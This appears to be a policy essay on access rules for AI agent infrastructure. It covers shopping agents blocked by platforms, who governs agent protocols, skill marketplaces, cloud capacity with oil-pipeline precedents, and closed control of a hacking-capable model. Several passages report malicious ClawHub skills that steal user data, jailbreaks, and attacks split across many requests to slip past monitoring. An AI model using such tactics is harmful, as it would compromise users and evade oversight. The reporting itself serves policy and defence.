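Platforms have a good case for shutting out agents to prevent fraud. Fraud systems look for behaviour that no human shopper would show, and an agent's behaviour often looks exactly like that. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that these go into secure storage and that Muse cannot see them. Users have other reasons for caution. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports that Perplexity faced a class action at the end of November about whether the setting that controls Comet's access to browsing history works.

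None of this requires a total ban. The platform could let customers grant an agent limited powers without handing over a password. For example, it might allow purchases of up to $100 sent to the customer's usual address, but no changes to that address, and let the customer cancel the permission at any time. The platform could then reasonably block agents that bypassed this system or did not identify themselves. But only the platform can build such a system, so an owner that declines to build one is partly responsible if it then objects that agents store passwords.

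Platforms also need to limit how much each customer can buy when goods are scarce. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers get seats for a popular concert tour. A limit of four tickets per customer deals with this problem whether a person or an agent buys them, as long as the platform enforces it for both.

United's policy does badly on this test, since it bars even an agent whose passenger approves the booking.

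**Cost and advertising.** The invented figures below describe an online store that pays 0.05 cents to serve one page.

| Per order | A person shops | An agent shops |
|---|---|---|
| Pages loaded | 8 | 200 |
| Cost of serving them | 0.4 cents | 10 cents |
| Advertising income | $3.00 | $0 |

If one shopper in ten used an agent, 100 orders would generate 2,720 page loads instead of 800. The added traffic is a real burden, but the store could cap an agent's requests, offer a cheaper data feed, or charge about 10 cents an order. The cost-based fee in the AI AGENT Act seems designed for this kind of burden.

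But the fee would recover only a thirtieth of what the store loses in advertising. TechSpot reports that Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in a year, around a tenth of its revenue, and suggests that this may be one of its reasons for keeping agents out. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable batteries skips the sponsored ones. Amazon's own complaint, Constantin reports, is that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products that ignore their shopping history. Some customers may value that history, but one who chose to use an agent has already decided to do without Amazon's suggestions.

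The platforms' best argument is that advertising helps pay for the store, so shoppers who use agents shift costs to everyone else. In the example, the store loses $10 × 3, or $30, on every 100 orders, and could recover it by adding 30 cents to each. That is a real transfer, though a small one at this level of use, and it would grow as more people used agents. The argument also leaves out advertising's drawbacks for shoppers. Sellers pay for sponsored places out of what they charge for batteries, and the sponsored product may not be the best one.

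A store can't make human customers read its advertisements, and it is hard to see why customers who send an agent should have a duty to do so. If lost advertising counted as a cost, the platform could charge almost any fee it liked, since only the platform knows how much an agent's visit would have earned. A store can still adapt by raising its general prices a little, or by inviting sellers to offer discounts instead of banners, since an agent will notice only the discounts.

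A more serious worry is that advertising money may move from platforms to agent companies. Meta is an advertising company, and a shopper who relies on its agent, Muse, sees what Muse recommends. If sellers begin paying Meta for those recommendations, customers will still get sponsored listings but will not know they are sponsored. Agent companies should therefore owe transparency to users as well as to platforms. An agent that takes a commission from a seller ought to tell the customer before it buys, and a company that hides such payments should lose the right of access that the customer's choice gave it.

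## Do open protocols and agent marketplaces need access rules?

Open protocols mostly don't need access rules, because anyone can already implement them for free. The case for rules is stronger for registries that verify an agent's identity, and for marketplaces that are the only route to a group of users. Any such rule has to allow screening. In early 2026, one marketplace for agent add-ons let almost anyone publish, and within weeks security researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons there.

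### Six protocols and who can change them

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the small company's booking agent look up the functions a hotel chain's system offers, then call the one that lists Friday's rooms. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, connects agents to one another. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that each agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it. The booking agent could read the card of the hotel chain's own agent and delegate the whole search to that agent.

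Payment involves several protocols. AP2 gives a shop and a bank proof that the customer approved a purchase. The Agentic Commerce Protocol and its rival, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), cover a purchase from the basket to the order. x402, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, lets one program pay another for a single request, such as a fare database lookup.

| Protocol | What it connects or proves | Who started it | Who can change it now |
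|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Agent to tool | Anthropic | Two lead maintainers, both Anthropic employees, have the final say |
| A2A | Agent to agent | Google | A committee of eight companies, as of March 2026 |
| AP2 | The customer's approval of a payment | Google | A working group of the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for logins |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Agent to shop | OpenAI and Stripe | The founding companies |
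| UCP | Agent to shop | Google | A council that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined in April 2026 |
| x402 | Payment between programs | Coinbase | The x402 Foundation, with 40 members at its launch in July 2026 |

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single standard will win. Supporting a few rival standards would still take much less work than having none. In *Explaining UCP*, Rijo (2026) writes that UCP exists because without a shared protocol every assistant needs its own connection to every shop. Ten assistants and 1,000 shops would need 10,000 connections. With one protocol, each assistant and each shop would implement it once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. Two rival protocols that everybody supports would take 2,020. So far, however, hardly anybody supports them. Rijo counted 26 sites using UCP in September 2026.

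The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, now hosts MCP, A2A and x402. MCP and A2A belong to its Agentic AI Foundation, which began in December 2025. That foundation's governing board handles strategy, budget and membership, while a technical committee approves projects, according to Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation*. The Linux Foundation provides the legal structure and leaves technical direction to others.

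Moving a protocol to a neutral owner doesn't always take control away from the company that wrote it. Under the Model Context Protocol project's published governance rules, lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers below them. Only lead maintainers can propose changes to these rules, so core maintainers could not call a vote to abolish the veto. The rules reserve no seats for companies, and people take part as individuals. But one lead maintainer, David Soria Parra, speaks for Anthropic in Agentic AI Foundation (2026). The other, Den Delimarsky, also worked there when he became a lead maintainer in April, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

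Anthropic's employees have good reason to use this power carefully. The lead maintainers have to explain their decisions in public, and competitors such as OpenAI and Google have built MCP into their own products. The licence also lets anyone copy the protocol and develop a different version, although that version is of little use until hotels and airlines adopt it. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to lock competitors out. It could more easily gain an advantage by approving features that Claude already supports and leaving other companies to catch up.

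Agent2Agent (A2A) instead divides power among competitors. Under its March 2026 governance file, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM each had one vote on the governing committee. Half the members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three companies could carry a vote at a meeting of four. The committee is due to choose a new arrangement around the end of 2026, about 18 months after the project began. A start-up can contribute code but has no vote. It has some antitrust protection, because a vote to exclude a competitor from the standard would be an agreement among rivals, as the Associated Press by-laws were.

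### How a server can refuse an agent that follows the protocol

Suppose the hotel chain offers its rooms through MCP, and the small company wants its booking agent to use them.

1. The company writes software that follows MCP. It needs nobody's permission and pays nothing.
2. The agent contacts the chain's server, which asks for a key. MCP has a specification for such authorization. The chain gives keys only to its partners.
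3. If the company does get a key, the server can still check the agent against a list of approved ones. A2A's signed cards make that kind of check more reliable, because an agent can't easily pose as another.
4. The server can then ask for money. Under x402, it can answer a request with payment terms, as Unchained explains, using a web status code called "Payment Required" that had long lain unused.
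5. After paying, the agent may get 10 requests a minute while a partner's agent gets 1,000, or it may see only the most expensive rooms.

The chain complies with the protocol at every step. The web already works this way. For example, Amazon's store runs on open web standards, but Amazon still blocks Meta's agent Muse.

Any shop can implement UCP today, but doing so does not get it a place in Google's own service alongside the protocol, where the customers are. Rijo (2026) reports in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* that merchants in the United States can choose features such as checkout inside Google's products only after Google selects them.

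The Agentic AI Foundation has warned that the basic protocol layer for agents "should not become another toll road". Most tolls, though, will come from server owners, whom no protocol committee controls. An access rule therefore has to bind those owners. A right to delegate would do so whichever protocol the agent used.

### Registries and identity checks

A server operator that wants to admit some agents and refuse others needs a way to identify them. The Agent Name Service, which became a Linux Foundation project on November 10, 2026, ties an agent's name to a domain name. The domain's owner registers the agent, publishes its identity through the same system that lets browsers find websites, and records it in a log that outsiders can inspect. Other agents can then confirm that identity before dealing with the agent. Eleven organizations support the project.

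This design adds little new control over who gets a name, since almost anyone can buy a domain. The control lies with whoever decides which identities to trust. On the web, for example, browsers warn people away from sites without a valid certificate, and browser makers choose whose certificates count. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established issuer, after repeated compliance failures. Within a year Entrust had sold that part of its business. Google had a respectable reason, but few issuers could survive such a decision by the maker of the most popular browser, even if it were unjustified.

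Firms that sell agents are already helping to write the identity checks. The FIDO Alliance has a working group on how a service can tell that an agent really acts for a user. When it started in April, its chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta (FIDO Alliance, 2026). People from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that now develops AP2. These companies know the problem best, and CVS, at least, takes part as a retailer, but small agent companies have no comparable say.

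A separate project, the Personal Agent Protocol, comes from Meta, Walmart, Stripe and the start-up Sierra. It would let businesses distinguish agents from people and see what agents do on their sites, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined when the project was announced in October. A shop could use such a protocol to stop fraud or to admit only its partners' agents.

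Chan and colleagues compare linking an agent to a responsible person with a car's licence plate. A plate registry has to issue a plate to every car that meets the requirements, and has no say in where the car goes. An agent registry could sensibly have the same duty to serve, because its product is uniform, adding a customer costs little, and the requirements can be objective, such as proof of who is legally responsible. Chan and colleagues also point out that the identity need not be public, and could be open only to authorized parties, for example in a lawsuit. That would matter to a traveller who doesn't want every hotel to know who is asking about its prices.

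Under the duty, a hotel that refused every agent outside a partner's list could no longer use the excuse that it had no way to identify the others. The duty would not require the hotel to admit an agent with a plate.

### What a marketplace decides

Agents can gain new abilities from add-ons. The most common kind is a skill, a package of instructions and sometimes scripts that an agent loads when needed. Someone who builds a skill for comparing hotel cancellation terms will usually want to list it in a marketplace, and the marketplace's owner makes several decisions about it.

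A marketplace's first decision about a tool is whether to list it. Apple has reviewed every app before release since its App Store opened in 2008, under published guidelines, and a developer can appeal a rejection to a review board. When OpenAI opened a directory of apps inside ChatGPT in December 2025, it built them on the open protocol MCP but still reviewed each one. ClawHub, the marketplace for a popular agent called OpenClaw, took the opposite approach. In early 2026, any account more than a week old on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish there, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.

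Ranking can also limit access, because a listing that nobody sees does a developer about as little good as a rejection and is harder to complain about. Apple orders its App Store search results partly by relevance and popularity, and sells the top place as advertising.

Fees can determine whether an outside agent makes money. Apple's standard commission on digital sales has long been 30 percent, with a lower rate for small developers. Suppose a booking agent sells for $10 a month and costs $6 a month to run. After a 30 percent commission, the developer keeps $1. If Apple sold an assistant with the same price and costs, it would keep $4.

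A marketplace's owner can also remove an add-on later. Marketplaces differ most in whether the developer can offer it elsewhere. In most countries, iPhone owners can get apps only from Apple's store, so a developer whose app is removed can no longer offer it to them. Skills work across agents, and authors can list the same skill on ClawHub, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. An author whom ClawHub wrongly rejects loses some users but can still reach people through the other two. A duty to list is therefore much easier to justify for Apple than for ClawHub.

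### What loose screening produced

Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones (OffSeq, *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users*). It traced 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign (Underhill, 2026, *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*). In March, Cisco put the campaign's total above 800 (cited in *SKILLLITE*, 2026). The security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, eight of which were still public when it published its findings. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports a wider search, across several public registries, that found far fewer malicious skills.

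| Who counted | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 341 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 12 percent |
| Cisco | Over 800 | ClawHub's whole registry | About 20 percent |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 157 | 98,380 in public registries | 0.16 percent |

The shares differ by a factor of more than a hundred, mostly because they measure different things. Koi and Cisco looked at one marketplace during an attack, while the lowest figure covers only skills with confirmed harmful behaviour. Snyk's 76 is also a minimum. *Technical Report* (2026) reaches the same number and explains that its researchers did not have time to check everything their software had flagged. The 20 percent figure therefore can't be used as the share of all agent skills that are malicious, nor 0.16 percent as the risk on ClawHub in February.

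In every count, a few people did most of the damage. One actor accounted for 54.1 percent of the activity in the wider study. VPN Central reports that by February 5 researchers had tied 1,184 bad packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. If ClawHub had capped new accounts at ten skills each, those 12 accounts could have published at most 120. The attackers would have opened more accounts, so a cap would also need some check on who was behind them. But such a rule would exclude almost no honest authors, and nobody would have to judge the skills themselves.

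Judging skills is difficult because so many are submitted. Snyk found that daily skill submissions grew from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February. If a person needs half an hour to review a skill, 500 a day would take 250 hours, or about 31 full-time reviewers, up from about three a few weeks earlier.

Marketplaces now scan skills automatically and show users the results. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that ClawHub's scanner marked 46.8 percent of the marketplace's skills as suspicious, against 23 percent at Skills.sh and 6 percent at SkillsDirectory. Many of the skills marked at ClawHub must be legitimate. In a marketplace of 10,000 skills where 12 percent are malicious, as in Koi's audit, a scanner that flags 46.8 percent and catches every malicious skill would flag 1,200 malicious skills and 3,480 legitimate ones. Removing everything it flagged would remove almost three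 legitimate skills for each malicious one.

### Four kinds of rule

Neutral governance addresses the risk that one company rewrites a standard to suit its own agent. It works best when the rules spread votes among companies, as A2A's do, and it would work better for MCP if core maintainers could overrule a lead maintainer. It doesn't stop a server's owner from refusing to answer requests, and it does little for companies too small to send an engineer to the meetings.

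Publishing the admission criteria lets a rejected developer check whether the owner applied them evenly. An owner can still tailor the criteria to its own product, which is also a concern with Google's certification of outside assistants on Android. Publishing ranking criteria also helps spammers manipulate the rankings, so an owner can reasonably disclose the main factors and keep the exact formula secret.

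Notice and appeal would help the developers of those 3,480 good skills. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that platforms often block or degrade agents in secret, and proposes that platforms disclose how they treat them. The EU adopted a similar rule for online marketplaces in 2019, requiring them to give business users reasons and 30 days' notice before closing an account. Thirty days is far too long for malware, and the EU rule allowed exceptions. A marketplace owner should be able to suspend an add-on first, then give its reasons at once and decide an appeal within days. The weakness of this process is that an owner that sells a competing product is a poor judge of appeals, and an outside judge costs money that a free marketplace may not have.

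Fair licensing terms matter if somebody holds a patent on part of a standard. Companies that help write standards often promise to license such patents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, but the two sides can disagree widely about what is reasonable. Motorola asked Microsoft for a rate worth about $4 billion a year for patents on Wi-Fi and video standards, and in 2013 a judge set it at about $1.8 million. Under MCP's open-source licence, contributors grant their patent rights for free, which avoids such disputes with them. The licence does not bind a company that holds a patent but never contributed.

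None of these rules handles ranking well, and agents make ranking more important. A person searching an app store might scroll past the first few results, but an agent that needs a hotel tool may pick one without its user ever seeing the list. If a marketplace puts its own tool first, published criteria and an appeal process won't help a rival that the marketplace approves and lists but never shows. The rival would need a record of which tools the agent considered and which it chose, like the routing records that Besanson and Celani want model providers to keep.

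## Should computing power built for one firm's agents be open to others?

A firm that builds a data center only for its own agents should normally be free to keep others out. A cloud provider that already rents computers to the public has a much weaker case for putting its own agents ahead of its customers'. Sharing computing power costs the owner more than sharing most other agent infrastructure, because a chip that is busy with one firm's model can't run another's at the same time, while a marketplace can add a listing for almost nothing.

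### Three kinds of data center

Meta builds data centers to run its own AI. In 2025 it said its Prometheus site in Ohio would start up in 2026 with about one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

OpenAI gets some of its computing power from a site in Abilene, Texas, where it is the only user. The developer Crusoe built the site, and the cloud provider Oracle leases and runs it. The 2025 plan was for about 1.2 gigawatts of power.

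Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a public cloud that rents computers to almost anyone, including companies that sell AI agents. It also runs Amazon's own Nova models. Amazon said in October 2025 that AWS had added more than 3.8 gigawatts of power capacity in a year.

Legal ownership is a poor guide to whether a data center is private or shared. In 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl took 80 percent of the venture that owns Meta's Louisiana data center, and Meta leases the site back. For rivals it is still a private data center, so an access rule should depend on who can use the computers.

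### The oil pipelines

The closest precedent is the part of the Hepburn Act of 1906 that made interstate oil pipelines common carriers. Standard Oil then controlled the only practicable route for oil from the fields east of California to the Atlantic. It refused to carry a producer's oil unless the producer first sold it to Standard, at a price Standard more or less dictated. Standard could then claim that it moved only its own oil and so was not a carrier for anyone else.

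One company in its system, Prairie Oil & Gas, got about 12,000 barrels a day from its own wells and bought about 70,000, roughly 85 percent of its oil, from other producers.

The pipeline companies sued when the Interstate Commerce Commission ordered them to file their rates, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against nearly all of them in the *Pipe Line Cases* (1914). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that they already carried everybody's oil and were "common carriers now in everything but form." The law only barred them from insisting on buying the oil first. They could stop running the pipelines, but otherwise they had to run them as carriers.

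The Court exempted one company, Uncle Sam Oil, which piped oil from its own wells in Oklahoma to its own refinery in Kansas. Holmes compared this to a man pumping a pail of water from his well to his house, which nobody would call being in the water transportation business. Chief Justice Edward White agreed with the result but thought that Uncle Sam did transport oil. He would have exempted it because he thought Congress could not turn a purely private business into a public one without paying for it.

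Justice Joseph McKenna dissented. He wrote that none of the companies had ever offered to carry oil for others, and that the right to keep others out is what makes something property. He also thought it odd that buying oil should make a company a carrier. He warned that the larger companies might stop buying, which would make them as free of carrier duties as the Uncle Sam Oil Company and leave small producers with nobody to sell to.

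Common carrier status did not guarantee that a pipeline was useful to outsiders. New York and Pennsylvania had already made some of Standard's lines common carriers, so Standard ended those lines near the state border, at places where only it had equipment to receive the oil. After the ruling, the Prairie line required shipments of at least 100,000 barrels, far more than a small producer could supply at once. The Commission cut the minimum to 10,000 barrels in 1922.

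### Which data centers resemble Standard's pipelines?

Meta's private data centers most closely resemble Uncle Sam Oil's pipeline. Meta's agent does work for millions of outsiders, but Uncle Sam's refinery also sold its products to the public, and a traveller who books a flight through Meta's agent is buying a booking, not computer time. Meta would look more like Standard Oil if it ran other companies' agents on its computers only after they handed their customers over to Meta.

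In Abilene, OpenAI is like an oil company that rents a pipeline. Oracle has chosen one customer and signed a long contract, which is ordinary private carriage, so the small company with the booking agent has no claim to space there. The company may still have a claim to use OpenAI's models, which run on such computers and which OpenAI sells to the public.

The public cloud is the nearest match to Standard, because outsiders' work already runs through it. This would not change if Amazon's own models came to use most of the machines. In *United States v. Victoria, Fisher, & Western Railroad Company*, another 1914 case, the railroads mostly hauled their owners' logs and lumber. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a railroad was a carrier if the public had a right to demand service, however little the public used it.

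The comparison is imperfect because Standard controlled the only practicable route for Oklahoma producers, while AWS has only about a quarter of the world cloud market and a new AI company can compare several clouds. A duty is therefore less urgent, but not unworkable, and the pipeline law had no market share test.

An owner could try to escape the duty by leasing whole buildings from its public cloud to its own AI subsidiary. The Lackawanna railroad used a similar arrangement with its coal company. An access rule would have to treat such a lease as the owner's own use.

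### The Vanderbilt blueprint

The most detailed plan for the cloud comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research center that favors utility-style regulation. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes a federal law that would cover public clouds of any size and exempt private ones. Ramzanali accepts that this exemption leaves firms such as Meta free to build their own computing power and run their own models on it.

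Under a separation rule, a company could not own both a cloud and the AI models, applications or finished software that depend on it. Amazon would have to give up either AWS or products such as Nova, and the separated companies could not share staff or directors. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain, because some customers avoid a cloud that competes with them.

Separating cloud companies from their AI businesses wouldn't guarantee other firms access to computing power, since an independent AWS could still lease every new data center to the highest-paying AI company. A cloud company with its own models does have the same conflict of interest as a railroad with its own coal mines, so High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* goes too far when it rejects the railroad analogy altogether and doubts that separation would solve any problem. But a breakup is a drastic remedy for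 favoritism that an auditor might be able to catch.

Under a neutrality rule, cloud providers would follow much the same equal treatment rule that Ramzanali and Rajan later proposed for model providers, including a ban on giving preferred customers priority when supply is short. They also could not offer discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount.

The plan would also ban cloud credits, the free computing that providers give to start-ups. Credits tie young companies to one cloud, but they also cover many early experiments, and the small booking company might reasonably prefer to keep them.

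Interoperability rules would let customers move their data out for free and run one job across several clouds. Ramzanali's example is a life science company that stores its work on AWS, trains its models on CoreWeave because chips are cheaper there, and deploys them on Google's cloud. An agency would decide which products have to work together, and providers would pay for the connections.

Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* also proposes combining a breakup with fair terms, but it would put a dedicated regulator in charge and states more plainly that the cloud must serve all comers.

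### What Europe and Britain require

EU law so far does more to help customers leave a cloud provider than to help them gain access to one. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires providers to help customers switch and, from January 12, 2027, bans them from charging for it, including through egress fees. Customers that use two clouds side by side may still have to pay the cost of transferring data between them.

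Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call removing data transfer fees "benignly unproductive" and would rather break up large providers' product bundles. The hypothetical booking company supports their view, since free data transfers would have cut almost none of its switching bill.

On December 8, 2026, the EU designated AWS and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, the first cloud services designated under it. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their size, nearly two decades of leadership, and proprietary features that make it hard to switch. The companies have six months to comply.

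The act had not covered the two clouds until then because its usual test counts users, and clouds sell mostly through contracts with businesses. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, explains that the act will require them to let customers move data out continuously and switch between software services on the cloud, but that few of its other articles suit cloud computing. Its general duty to offer fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not clouds. A separate EU investigation into whether the act works for the cloud is still open.

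Britain has relied on voluntary steps. In 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had significant market power and up to 40 percent of British cloud spending. It also found that Microsoft charged rival clouds much more for some of its software than it charged its own cloud's customers, which is the kind of favoritism a neutrality rule targets.

An inquiry group recommended investigations that could have led to binding rules for the AWS and Microsoft clouds. In March 2026 the regulator's board instead accepted changes the companies offered and decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* that by October both companies had dropped fees for customers who leave and had connected their data centers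 directly to Google's. The regulator still wants customers to be able to manage logins across clouds more easily, and will check again in spring 2027.

The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching, at least somewhat. If so, agents may loosen the lock-in that now worries the companies that make them. But none of these European or British measures would get the booking company any chips when a cloud is full.

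### Who goes short?

Suppose a public cloud has 100 units of computing power. It has promised 60 to its owner's agents, and outsiders ask for 80, so total demand is 140. Several rules for sharing the 100 units look fair.

| Rule | Owner gets | Outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, and the owner ordered first | 60 | 40 |
| First come, first served, and the outsiders ordered first | 20 | 80 |
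| Pro rata, so everyone gets 71 percent of their request | 43 | 57 |
| Pro rata, after the outsiders double their requests | 27 | 73 |
| Auction, with outsiders bidding $3 a unit and the owner $2 | 20 | 80 |
| Auction, with the owner bidding $3.50 | 60 | 40 |

The rule of first come, first served has the longest history in communications. Ramzanali recounts that in 1860 Congress made it a condition of its subsidy for the transcontinental telegraph. It suited telegrams because each took minutes, so a late customer didn't wait long. But training a model can occupy thousands of chips for months, so a start-up that applies a day late could miss a year's business. The rule also favors the owner, which knows before anyone else when new machines will be ready.

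A pro rata cut spreads the shortage evenly, but it rewards users who exaggerate their needs. The outsiders in the table gain 16 units by asking for twice what they need, and the owner can do the same. Basing shares on past use would stop this but leave newcomers with nothing.

An auction gives computing power to whoever values it most, at least when the bidders are independent. An owner that bids in its own auction pays its bid to itself. If a unit earns the owner $2 in its agent business and an outsider would pay $3 for it, a separate computing company would sell to the outsider. But if depriving a rival of that unit brings the owner another $1.50 from customers, keeping it is worth $3.50, so the owner outbids the outsider. This is the best argument for Ramzanali's separation rule, which would force the AI business to pay real money for its computing power.

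Each of these rules treats similar customers alike, yet the owner's share ranges from 20 units to 60, so a nondiscrimination duty alone can't settle how much the owner should get. Ramzanali's ban on giving preferred customers priority would stop the owner from jumping a queue, but it doesn't set the queue's order. It is also unclear whether an advance reservation counts as forbidden priority. That should depend on whether outsiders could have reserved capacity at the same time and price as the owner.

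Oil pipeline regulation offers a workable model. Oil pipelines are common carriers, but federal regulators have generally let a new pipeline commit up to 90 percent of its capacity to customers who sign long contracts. The pipeline must first offer those contracts publicly, in what the industry calls an open season, and keep the remaining capacity for everyone else.

On that model, the cloud would offer 90 units on, say, three-year contracts. If the owner asks for 60 and outsiders who can plan ahead ask for 50, a pro rata split gives the owner 49 and the outsiders 41. The other 10 units go to customers with short-term needs, who want 30 and still face a shortage. Asking for double would no longer be free, because a customer would have to pay for three years of computing it didn't need.

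A government might also want to put emergencies first. Ramzanali would designate the cloud as critical infrastructure, which would let the federal government allocate capacity for defense. Hospitals and emergency services would need a separate provision.

### Would anyone still build?

The main objection to this, from McKenna's dissent, is that owners build facilities to gain an advantage and will build less if they have to share it. In the pro rata example, an owner that needs 60 units would have to build 140 to be sure of getting them. Outsiders would rent the other 80, but they could leave when the shortage ended, and the owner would still owe money for the buildings.

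This objection is persuasive for private data centers and is a good reason to exempt them. It is weaker for a public cloud, which built most of its capacity to rent out. Under the open season rule, the cloud could set a price that covers the cost of construction, and three-year contracts would make customers share the risk of a slump. For the same reason, Ramzanali's ban on discounts for committed spending seems too strict. A provider can borrow more cheaply against signed contracts, and a discount available to every customer on the same terms does not favor one customer over another.

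Ramzanali replies, more boldly, that there is already too much investment. He told the Senate that trillions of dollars were being invested in pursuit of tens of billions in revenue, and warned of a crash. The revenue figure looks low next to Menlo's estimate of business spending on AI, but investment still far exceeds revenue. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes a companion plan to turn data centers stranded by a crash into a public cloud. Even if he is right about a bubble, using access rules to deter investment would be a clumsy way to prevent one and would worsen any present shortage.

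McKenna's warning that the companies might stop buying oil is harder to answer. A cloud provider that dislikes its duties could similarly keep its next data center for private use, or lease it whole to one AI company, leaving the small booking company to compete for fewer machines. Regulators can't easily forbid this without taking over the provider's construction plans. They can make it less tempting by keeping the duties light, setting no price caps and letting the owner reserve as much as it wants on the same terms as everyone else. They could also require a provider to give customers a year's notice before withdrawing capacity they already use.

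## What does closed control do for safety, and what does it cost?

Closed control means the owner alone decides who may use a system and how. It can keep a dangerous ability away from most attackers for some months. Anthropic used it in 2026 to hold back a model that could break into computer networks, which gave the makers of important software time to look for weaknesses. But Anthropic also chose who got that time, and in June a single letter from the US government was enough to cut off every customer worldwide from two later models.

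### Five powers that depend on closed control

A provider with closed control can vet customers, monitor use, withdraw service, release a model in stages and patch it centrally. It gives up all five if it makes the model open-weight, because it can't see or stop what people do with their own copies.

Vetting stops some attackers before they start. ClawHub's loose screening failed to do this, but Anthropic has been much stricter with its most dangerous models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), organizations must meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Otherwise, a thief could reach a model through a careless customer.

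Monitoring can catch misuse that looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. An attacker might split a break-in into 50 small programming questions and ask them from five accounts. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It also reports that it has caught large-scale attempts to copy Claude by collecting its answers. This monitoring reduces business customers' privacy.

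A provider that can withdraw service can limit the damage when safeguards fail. Anthropic suspects that no provider can prevent every jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), so it tries to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, then to detect and stop attacks quickly. A provider can stop an attack only if it can still cut the attacker off.

Staged release gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. By June 2026, the first 50 or so organizations with early access to Anthropic's withheld model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. For example, a company that found 200 flaws and could fix 20 a week would need ten weeks. If everyone got the model after three weeks, attackers could use it to search for the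 140 flaws still unfixed.

A central patch protects every user at once. When the US government objected in June to a weakness in the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic strengthened them before the model returned, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers didn't have to install anything. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it can't make people delete the old one.

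None of these powers restrains the owner, since the July 2026 incident at the model-sharing site Hugging Face came from an AI lab's own agents.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not put it on general sale. The model had found thousands of zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes this to the model's general skill with code, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find its weak points. Anthropic therefore could not easily sell the coding ability without the hacking ability.

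The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was holding back. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

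A success rate of three in ten is more worrying than it sounds, because software can repeat the attack. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of success, an attacker would have an 83 percent chance of getting in at least once in five attempts.

The test network was easier than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had a way into their networks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version had finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second network, which the April version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the institute had estimated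 in November 2025 that cyber ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview then exceeded the faster trend.

### Who got access

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations the model for defensive work, instead of releasing it publicly. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free usage.

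Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported the program's next expansion in mid-April. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

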